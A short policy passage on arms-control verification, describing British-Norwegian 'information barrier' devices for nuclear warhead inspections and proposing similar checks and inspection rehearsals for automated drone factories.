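Research on nuclear disarmament offers one possible answer to Coe and Vaynman's problem. From 2007, British and Norwegian specialists developed a device called an "information barrier" and practised inspections with mock warheads. The device keeps its measurements secret and shows the inspector only a green or red light. Both sides would have to trust its software, so the designers kept it as simple as they could. A similar device in a drone plant could test the air for explosives, or compare the weight of each drone with an approved design, without revealing anything else.

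Inspectors are also losing practice. American and Russian teams last inspected each other's nuclear bases in early 2020, and the New START treaty, which allowed these inspections, expired in February 2026. Governments could rehearse inspecting an automated factory without a new treaty. One team could secretly switch part of a real drone plant to making a mock weapon, while another tried to detect the change from power readings, deliveries and monitors at the gate.
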